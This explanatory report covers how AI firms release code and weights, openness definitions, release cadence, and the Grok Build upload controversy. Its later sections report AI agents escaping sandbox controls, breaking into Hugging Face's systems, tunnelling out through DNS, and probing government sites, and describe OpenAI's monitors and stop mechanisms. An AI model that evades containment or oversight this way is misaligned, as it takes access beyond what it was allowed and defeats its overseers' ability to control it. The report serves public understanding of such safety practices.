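# How AI developers publish code and model weights: release frequency, reasons for openness, and promises kept or missed

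## What AI developers can publish and how it is counted

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a collection of files. Some hold program code, others hold the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, and the rest hold text such as test results, notes on the training data and instructions for use. The company that builds a model decides for each file whether to keep it private, sell access to it or let anyone download it. It also decides how often to publish new versions, called its release cadence. Some companies announce these decisions in advance. People use "open" and "released" for quite different sets of files, so comparing an announcement with what the company later did requires more precise terms.

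### The parts of an AI system

As Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first run training code over a very large general collection of text to produce a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. They then train it further on narrower material, such as questions paired with good answers, to produce the final weights. A separate program, the inference code, runs the finished model.

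*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, divides everything this process produces into 17 components. The main ones are these:

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | The program that runs the finished model | Run the model, given the weights; see how the program prepares inputs and outputs |
| Training code | The program and settings that produced the weights | Study the method; train a similar model, given data and enough computing power |
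| Base weights | The numbers after general training | Build a differently behaved model; compare with the final weights to see what later training changed |
| Final weights | The numbers in the finished model | Run, test and modify the model on private hardware, including its safeguards |
| Training data | The text, images or other material | Look for bias, private records or leaked test questions; retrain |
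| Data card | A summary of the data and how the developer collected it | Judge likely gaps, without being able to confirm the summary |
| Evaluation code and data | The developer's tests | Repeat the tests and compare scores |
| Model card or system card | The developer's account of the model, its tests and its limits | Learn the intended uses and known risks |

Several of these are of little use alone. Inference code cannot run a model without its weights, and the weights are unusable without the architecture (the layout of the model's layers and connections). *The Model Openness Framework* therefore grades combinations of components. Its lowest class, Open Model, includes the architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results and the two cards. That is enough to use and adapt a model but not to confirm all of its producer's claims. Open Tooling adds the training, inference and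 evaluation code, so that outsiders can test some of those claims. Open Science adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved at intermediate points in training.

Developers withhold data more often than any other component, according to the framework. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists privacy, consent and intellectual property among the reasons for withholding data, and competition and misuse among the reasons for withholding training code.

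### Repositories, commits and licences

Developers usually keep code in a repository, which stores files along with each file's history. The hosting site GitHub compares a repository to a project's folder, which can be public or private. Each recorded change is a commit. According to GitHub's *Commits*, a commit can cover one file or many, and it has a unique ID that identifies what changed, when and by whom. A commit can be as small as a corrected comma or as large as a replacement of half the program. Developers can also tag a commit, typically to mark a release such as "v1.0", according to the manual for Git, the program that keeps these histories. A tag gives outsiders a definite version to cite and download, while the current code may change within hours.

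People who can read published files still need a licence to use them. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* warns that a public repository without a licence stays under ordinary copyright, so nobody else may reproduce the code, distribute it or build on it.

Weights also come with licences, and courts have tested few of their terms. In the October 2026 lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, separated permissive licences from custom ones. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, modify, sell and redistribute a model if they keep the notice. Custom licences add conditions. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for instance, requires inference services with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement. Terms can also change between versions. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under MIT in June 2026, then released GLM-5.3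 in August under a custom licence that requires a security review for users above $10 billion. Google moved from a custom licence, which allowed it to remotely restrict use of the first three generations of Gemma, to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

### One program, two commit counts

A code snapshot is a copy of internal code published without the history of how the team wrote it. If a team changes a program twenty times in private and copies the result into a public repository that evening, outsiders see one commit. They would have seen twenty if the team had worked in the public repository, although the files would be identical at the end of the day.

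Google did almost exactly this with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library announced on 9 November 2015 (Dean and Monga, 2015). The early commit log is preserved in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Google published the whole library in a single "Initial commit" on 7 November. On 2 December, one commit bundled twenty numbered internal changes, including a corrected typo, a bug fix and a new mathematical function for neural networks. By 6 January 2016, Google was publishing internal changes as separate commits. Under that method, the December batch would have counted as twenty commits for the same work. The separate commits were not always better explained. One from January is described only by a change number and the placeholder author "A. Unique TensorFlower".

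Commit counts can also shrink later, because developers can squash several commits into one or force-push, which overwrites the public history with a different version. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) measured the effect using World of Code, an archive that keeps commits even after their projects have erased them, and found that counting only the currently visible commits understated real output by 10.82%. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) found rewritten histories in 1.22 million repositories. Some developers had removed private keys committed by mistake, while others had changed a project's licence retroactively. A repository's current state is therefore imperfect evidence of what its owner had published a year earlier, and under what terms.

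### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. Most models that companies advertise as open source are open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta supplies the weights and inference code under a restrictive licence, but not the training code.

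Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves it for systems that anyone may use for any purpose, study, modify and share, without asking permission. In version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, it holds that people can exercise those freedoms only if the developer supplies three things:

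- the parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third requirement calls for a complete description of all the training data and a list of where to obtain whatever is public or for sale, but not for the data itself. Summaries often blur this distinction. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026), for example, describes training data as a key element of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's accompanying FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, goes a little further than the definition's text and states that developers must share any data that the law lets others copy and reshare. They may withhold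 data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier objected to this in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, a November 2024 post on his blog, Schneier on Security. A neural network gets its behaviour from its training data, so Schneier considers the data its source code and thinks a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data, and that requiring every dataset would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

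The reply is fairly convincing for the freedom to modify, since a programmer with the weights and code can retrain a model on new examples without seeing the old ones. It is weaker for the freedom to study. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on private records, or on the questions later used to test it, needs the data or has to trust the developer's description. Still, the definition does exclude some models. When volunteers tried it out, EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. The organisation does not certify individual systems.

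### From fully closed to fully open

Access to AI models ranges from closed to open. Solaiman described six levels of access in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues gave a seven-step version in February 2026 that divides some of those levels more finely. The examples below are theirs, except the last, which comes from Lambert's list of fully open models.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
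|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other software to the developer's servers | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, still on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
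| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without use restrictions | OLMo (Ai2) |

Unlike the other steps, the move from an API to open weights is irreversible. A company can shut off an API or repair the model behind it, but it can do neither to copies of the weights that people already have. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the benefits and risks of a downloadable release also depend on exactly which parts the developer releases together. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that people can use them, since, as Solaiman notes, ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models.

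Some developers move along the range over time. In a staged release, a developer opens access in steps and watches the effects of each before taking the next. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months. Stability AI planned a similar release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Under a policy of delayed opening, by contrast, a developer publishes a model's weights only after it has a newer model in use. Safety arguments about either policy often depend on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small increases in risk can still add up to a large one.

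### Five checks on a promise

If a company announces, "We will open-source our new model in the coming weeks," people need to answer five questions to tell later whether it kept its word.

A record of a developer's promise needs to specify what was promised and for which model. "Open-source" might mean weights under a custom licence or everything that the Open Source Initiative requires. In a table of model families, Stoltz and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT family as having open weights. That is correct, since OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but it would mislead anyone hoping to download GPT-5.

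A promise to release something in "the coming weeks" has no last day, so a slow release never counts as late. A calendar date gives a clear deadline. A condition such as "once the next model is out" does so only if outsiders can see when it is met. The date on a commit or tagged version is some evidence of when the developer delivered, but an independent archive's record is better because Git takes its date from the developer's own computer.

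Checking whether a release is complete requires a list of the parts it should contain, made before the release if possible. *The Model Openness Framework* provides such a list, and it excludes a release from any class that requires a component the release lacks or offers only under an unsuitable licence. If a company promised "the model and training code" but published weights with inference code, the release is useful but lacks the training code, which was half of the promise.

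A single upload can satisfy a promise to publish a model, but a promise of regular updates creates a new deadline each time. X undertook to publish its feed-ranking code every four weeks, so the record has to cover every four-week interval. A total commit count is not enough, because a developer could make a hundred commits in one week and then miss every deadline for the next six months.

The last question is how far outsiders can verify delivery. Anyone can confirm that files exist and read the licence. With weights, inference code and evaluation code, a competent outsider can rerun the developer's tests and see whether the scores match. It is much harder to confirm that published code is the same code a company runs on its own servers, because the public repository contains only what the company chose to copy there. The framework's classes also rely on what producers report about themselves,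 though others can file disputes. Since owners can rewrite a repository's history, anyone checking a promise should save a dated copy of the announcement, the files and the licence on the day they appear.

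## What public code repositories and commit histories show

Hugging Face keeps a commit history for every model it hosts, much as GitHub does for code, and researchers have used those histories to study how models change after release. Most of the language models they examined are adaptations of a few hundred base models, so the results describe general practice on the site better than the practice of any large AI company. The coding tools that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer to programmers are a better source of information about those companies.

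### How often models change after release

Most models on Hugging Face change very little. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño et al., 2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The average gap between commits was 52.6 days but the median was 27 minutes, probably because uploaders make several commits in one sitting and a minority come back weeks or months later.

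A high commit count doesn't necessarily mean active development. The repository with the most commits, CivitAI_model_info, had 97,237, while the highest count among the 100 most popular models was 185, for the image generator OrangeMixs. BLOOM had 108.

*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) examined what the commits changed in a random sample of 50,000 of the roughly 380,000 models on the site in November 2023. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort 235,128 commits into one or more categories, based on each commit's title, message, list of files and changes to settings. The largest categories were training infrastructure (31% of commits), output data (31%) and project metadata (27%).

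Castaño and colleagues take this as a sign that developers are concentrating on better training, but that seems too strong. Gemini labeled the commits without the contents of the weight files, and the paper's example of a training-infrastructure commit adds a single setting to make an image model compatible with another piece of software. The researchers adjusted their instructions to Gemini until its labels closely matched their own, but checked the match on samples of only 35 commits.

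Across all 380,000 models studied, developers edited README files 224,789 times and the most common weight file, pytorch_model.bin, 137,669 times. Documentation accounted for about 40% of commits made more than a week after the previous one. A recent "last updated" date may therefore mean only that somebody edited the documentation.

Release tags make real updates easier to find, but only about 550 of the 380,000 models had any. The researchers compared successive tagged releases of 27 models and found that developers had mostly changed the values of the weights and kept the architecture the same.

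### Version numbers and unexplained changes

Many software projects follow semantic versioning, in which the version number indicates the type of change. Going from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 means that programs written for the old version may not work with the new one, while going to 1.1.0 adds features and going to 1.0.1 fixes bugs. Hugging Face has no such rule. Developers there often create a separate repository for each version and put any version number in the repository's name.

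In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues collected 52,227 language models in March 2024 and found version numbers in the names of 3,471, or 6.64%. They left out 1,497 models that required the owner's permission to download, such as Meta's Llama 2, so their sample underrepresents big developers.

The paper is often unclear about how many changes go unexplained. Its abstract says that neither names nor documentation reflect 40.87% of weight-file changes, but in its table of file types, 40.87% is the proportion of all file changes that affected weight files (524,419 out of 1,282,874). The paper also divides the 3,471 named versions by those 524,419 changes and concludes that names reflect only 0.66% of them. This exaggerates the problem because developers split the weights of large models across several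 files, so one new version can produce dozens of changes. Some training programs also upload intermediate results automatically, and a repository normally keeps its name when its files change.

A smaller comparison in the same paper is more useful. The researchers sampled 330 models with major version numbers (such as v2) and 288 with minor ones (such as v1.2), then looked for the version before or after each. They could not find one for 57% of the major versions and 65% of the minor ones. This is what the pairs they did find looked like:

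| What differed between the two versions | Major versions | Minor versions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13% | 0% |
| Size of the weight file | 67% | 48% |
| Model card | 71% | 80% |

Major version numbers are somewhat informative, since the weights and the base model were both more likely to change in major versions than in minor ones. But the researchers found no significant difference between major and minor versions in the kinds of change that developers described in the documentation. Some developers described no changes at all. For example, the weight file for Superswallow-70b changed between v0.2 and v0.3, but the only change to the README was the model's name.

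The figures for weight files are probably too low, because the researchers compared file sizes. Retraining can change every number in a file without making it larger, and Castaño and colleagues found that this sort of change was typical between releases. Neither study gives a reliable overall rate of unexplained version changes.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them. The publishers blamed time pressure and technical complexity for incomplete documentation. Users made up for it by comparing several sites, testing models themselves and checking other users' opinions. Only about 7% of invited publishers took part, and people who neglect documentation may also be less likely to answer a survey about it.

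A quiet repository can be misleading too, because many developers keep their training code on GitHub and their weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their GitHub repositories* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to show up on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and one often went quiet while the other continued. The developer of an Indonesian language model, for instance, made no changes on Hugging Face between late June and late September 2020, but that summer corrected model names, changed the base model and added a training script on GitHub. Anyone who downloaded the model from Hugging Face in August got outdated information.

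People who download weights can keep a known version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that users of a hosted service such as ChatGPT can't be sure of using the same version over time, because the company may change the model or the software around it without changing the version number.

### How four companies publish their coding tools

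A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. The part installed on the programmer's computer, called the harness, gathers the relevant text, sends it to the model and carries out the model's instructions. The model usually runs on the company's servers, so the company can publish the whole harness and keep the model's weights private.

| Tool | Licence | Updates | What outsiders can see |
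|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | A new version about every three days, March to May 2026 | Source code and individual commits |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Apache 2.0 | Weekly stable releases in late 2025 | Source code and individual commits |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | All rights reserved, as of March 2026 | Frequent releases of the finished program | Documentation, plugins and a list of changes |
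| Grok Build (SpaceXAI) | Apache 2.0 since July 2026 | Periodic copies, sometimes on consecutive days | Source code without its internal history |

OpenAI first published Codex CLI in 2025. OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* dates version 0.109.0 to 4 March 2026, and Gitpedia's *Codex* dates version 0.135.0 to 28 May, so the minor version number rose by 26 in 85 days. Outsiders can also follow development through individual commits. In one from September 2025, preserved in a third-party copy of the repository, OpenAI (2025) lowered the version of another program that part of Codex needs, explained why this was possible and recorded the command used to test the change.

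Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025, also with public commits, and accepted patches from outside the company. By late 2025 it was scheduling a stable release every week and test builds every night.

Anthropic's public repository for Claude Code did not contain the program's source as of March 2026. On 31 March the company accidentally exposed the source by including a source map, a debugging file from which people can recover the original code, in a public release. Programmers could then read the code, but they had no licence to reuse it and no reason to expect updates. In one respect the leak was better evidence than a deliberate publication, because the source map came in the same package that customers were installing.

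### Why SpaceXAI opened Grok Build

SpaceXAI published its source on purpose but in a hurry. On 12 July 2026 a security researcher using the name cereblab released an analysis of the data that Grok Build was sending over the network. Version 0.2.93 was copying users' entire repositories to the company's cloud storage, although the company had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in a test on a 12 GB repository, traffic to and from the model came to about 192 KB, while a separate channel uploaded 5.10 GiB.

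Cereblab also asked Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reports that the tool uploaded the whole repository anyway, along with a commit history containing secret keys that had been gone from the current files for months. According to Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026), another user had run the tool in a home directory and reported that it uploaded SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), a password manager's database, documents and photos.

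SpaceXAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers. It also directed users to a /privacy command, but cereblab objected that it only controlled whether the company retained data and that the server setting was the real fix. On 14 July Elon Musk promised to delete everything Grok Build had uploaded and to open-source the tool after a security audit, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). Outsiders had no way to confirm the deletion. Axios noted in *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) that developers might still have to replace any passwords and keys in their repositories.

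The source code appeared on 15 July, which left little time for an audit. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) presents publication as a way to let people see how the tool works, extend it and run it with their own models. It doesn't mention the uploads, although the company did discuss data retention in a thread on X. Willison counted 844,530 lines of code in a single commit, about 3% of them from other projects. Readers could inspect the program but could not see when or why SpaceXAI had added the upload feature.

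Much of the upload code was still there, but Willison found that one of its functions now returned a fixed error message instead of sending data. Huxiu warned that the company could in theory turn uploads back on without updating the program. That worry is reasonable for installed versions whose behavior the server controls. It applies less clearly to the function Willison describes, because someone would have to edit the code to remove the fixed error.

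The Apache licence let outsiders act on what they found. Within a day, a commenter in skp1995's thread *Grok Build is open source* on the forum Hacker News listed eight modified versions, including one that removed the company's data collection. But SpaceXAI does not accept outside patches. Schmalbach explains in *Grok Build Is Open Source, but xAI Won’t Take Your Patches* that this is compatible with an open-source licence, which gives people rights over their copies but no say over the original. Someone who fixes a bug can share the fix, but has to reconcile it with every new version that SpaceXAI publishes.

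The copies of Grok Build's source code are snapshots, like Google's first TensorFlow commits, so their number can't fairly be compared with OpenAI's commit count. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026) records a snapshot on 15 August. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 9fabadea800f* (2026) describes the next day's snapshot, which had 14 main changes, including support for Arabic and Persian text and a crash fix.

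### Internal output is a different measure

In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also said that code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Neither figure measures disclosure. The 90% is about who wrote the code, and it would be the same if Anthropic published all of that code or none. The 45-fold increase compares the company's output with its own earlier output. Anthropic could have achieved it without making one additional public commit. (More code also doesn't necessarily mean a better product, since a program can grow through repetition.)

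Outsiders can't calculate what proportion of a company's internal changes become public, because companies don't publish the total. Even a complete history of one tool would show little about the rest of the company. For example, OpenAI shares far more of Codex CLI's development than Anthropic shares of Claude Code's, but Codex's public repository does not contain the GPT models the tool normally uses.

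### Matching public code to the program in use

Commit records are good evidence of when a company published files, how large each change was and when the updates stopped. On 10 September 2026, SpaceXAI's list of public repositories showed updates that day to Grok Build and to x-algorithm, which holds X's feed-ranking code. The company had last updated its Grok-1 model repository on 30 August 2024 and its repository of Grok's prompts, the standing instructions given to the chatbot, on 18 November 2025.

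The lack of updates should be read differently in each case. Grok-1 is a finished model, so its developer had no particular need to keep changing it. But the chatbot was still in service in September 2026, and anyone reading its published prompts then could not be sure that text nearly ten months old was still in use.

It can be hard to match public code to the program in use, as with Grok Build. Until 16 July its public copy was numbered 0.1.220-alpha.4, even though cereblab had already tested version 0.2.93. SpaceXAI then changed the number to 0.2.101, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026). The old number may have been just an outdated label, but outsiders could not tell from the number alone.

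According to the README for SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, each public copy of the code includes a file with the ID of the matching commit in the company's private repository. An auditor with access to both repositories could use the ID to compare them, but people without that access can't check that the code matches.

Programmers can avoid part of this problem by compiling the public source themselves instead of installing SpaceXAI's prebuilt program. They then know which code runs on their computers, but not what the company's servers do with the data they receive. They can also monitor what a program sends, which is how cereblab discovered the uploads three days before SpaceXAI published any source.

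## How often models are released and what sets the pace

Developers announce new models, so launches are easier to date than changes to code. Counting launches is harder because it requires deciding which ones matter. For example, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later, so a count of its releases that week could include both or only one.

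### A calendar of launches

The calendar below treats a model as new if its developer gave it a new name or version number and offered it as a main general-purpose language model. Launches on the same day count once. The calendar excludes smaller and faster versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and models for a single field, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 5 November 2026. It also excludes revised weights under an old version number, such as those DeepSeek published for V3 in March 2025 and for R1 in May.

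The 2025 dates are those of the developers' own announcements. The 2026 column is partial, and some of its months come from Lambert's timeline of open-weight models. Going by the day counts in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.6 Sol (by August), GPT-6 Astra (early September), GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 Nov) |
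| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (February), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), Gemini 4 Argon (by October), 4 Carbon (October, selected users only), 4 Neon (18 Nov) |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Grok 3 (17 Feb), Grok 4 (9 Jul), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov) | Grok 4.3 (by June), Grok 4.5 (9 Jul), Grok 4.7 (by early December) |
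| Meta | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark (April) |
| DeepSeek | R1 (20 Jan), V3.1 (21 Aug), V3.2 (29 Sep, as an experimental version) | V4-Pro (by September) |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max (January), Qwen3 (April), Qwen3-Max (September) | Qwen3.5 (February) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K1.5 (January), K2 (July), K2 Thinking (November) | K2.5 (January), K3 (July), K3.1 Pro (weights on 4 Nov) |

For the last complete year, 2025, the gaps between launches were as follows:

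| Developer | Gaps in days | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 87, 75, 55, 56 | 65.5 |
| OpenAI | 48, 113, 97, 29 | 72.5 |
| xAI | 142, 131 | 136.5 |
| Google | 48, 238 | 143 |

The medians for xAI and Google are each the average of only two gaps, so one more launch would have changed them a lot. The medians also depend on which releases count as main models. If GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss count, OpenAI's median falls from 72.5 days to 37.5, and adding Haiku 4.5 lowers Anthropic's to 55. Google was still updating Gemini 2.5 Pro during its 238-day gap, issuing revised previews without changing the version number.

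Google's pace in autumn 2026 was very different. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as the company's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). One of the models from that period, Gemini 4 Carbon, was open only to selected users when it took first place on the firm's index on 28 October. The count is therefore fair for models that Google finished and made available to at least some users, but it overstates how often the public got a new one.

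Anthropic's Fable releases haven't sped up in the same way. The three 2026 versions came out 84 and 69 days apart, close to the company's usual gap in 2025.

### New training runs and cheaper updates

Updating a model is faster and cheaper than training a new base model because the developer can start from existing weights and repeat only the later stages of training, without the long general run. According to AINews, by April 2025 OpenAI was planning for more frequent updates that relied less on major training runs, and was automating more of its safety tests to keep up.

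OpenAI released GPT-5.2 just 29 days after GPT-5.1, which left little time to start and finish a whole new model in between. GPT-5.2 may still have been more than a light update, since a large company can work on several projects at once.

As on Hugging Face, version numbers are a poor guide to how much work a developer did. SpaceXAI replaced the base model between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, although the version number rose by only 0.2. 钛媒体's *马斯克：Grok 4.5接近Opus，每月发一个新模型，AI圈要变天？* reports that the new base, V9, has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as before. Musk acknowledged that the older base, V8, had finished training in December 2025 with many fundamental flaws.

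### Computing capacity and rivals' launches

Developers need chips to train and test models and to answer customers' requests, and a popular launch can use up the chips they had set aside for training and testing. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing subscribers would have enough capacity.

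Spare chips don't guarantee fast releases. According to 钛媒体, SpaceXAI was using only 11% of the computing power at its Colossus 1 data center before leasing the capacity to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. Google pays about $920 million a month under a separate agreement. Either contract can end on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could take the chips back. All 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by March 2026, which probably limited releases more than hardware did.

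Rivals also seem to influence timing. OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all launched main models between 12 and 24 November 2025, and three of the four had done so that February, between the 17th and 27th. A company can't finish a training run at a few days' notice, but it can choose when to announce a model that is nearly ready. Competition may therefore explain the clusters better than it explains the number of launches per year. Some of the clustering may be chance.

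Competitors can also affect OpenAI's safety requirements. AINews quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework under which the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By contrast, in September 2026 Altman was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui reported that he had raised the idea at a staff meeting, but that it might be difficult to get the rivals to agree.

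### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the best-documented case of safety work delaying a release. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, defines levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI won't deploy it until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize those risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

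In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume.

Separately, OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

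OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested and applied to reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves through trial and graded results, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, though a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

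OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models in training. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which leaves fewer chips for research and customers. The monitoring isn't foolproof. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that a model's written reasoning, which the monitors examine along with other evidence, does not always reflect its actual motives.

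OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, this means Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most 35 days after the first warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long the safety work delayed the release, because the company had not announced a date for it.

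The second pause began on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a timeline based on OpenAI's own report. An agent in a training exercise exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the incident counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the response was much slower than the procedure OpenAI had described a month earlier called for.

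OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The November account dates the start of the pause five days earlier and connects it to the DNS incident. Readers of the September coverage could not have worked out the pause's length or main cause.

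On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. This is stronger evidence than a training pause that testing can affect release dates, because OpenAI had a specific product and chose not to ship it.

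### The review stages OpenAI introduced

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. 日本時事新聞 explains the three stages it sets out:

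- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment with no internet connection. A central system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
- **Internal deployment.** Staff use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, company Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect misconduct, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions.
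- **External deployment.** OpenAI runs further safety tests and looks again at the alerts from internal use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models, and the company publishes a system card.

At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each step, and the company can stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short. OpenAI still largely regulates itself, though. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions and a board committee oversees them, but under the 2025 framework the company's leaders could reject the group's recommendations.

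The stages add work but don't set a minimum waiting time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended that approach in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), arguing that companies need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Axios cautioned that market pressure will affect how much time they take. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had kept to a fixed delay.

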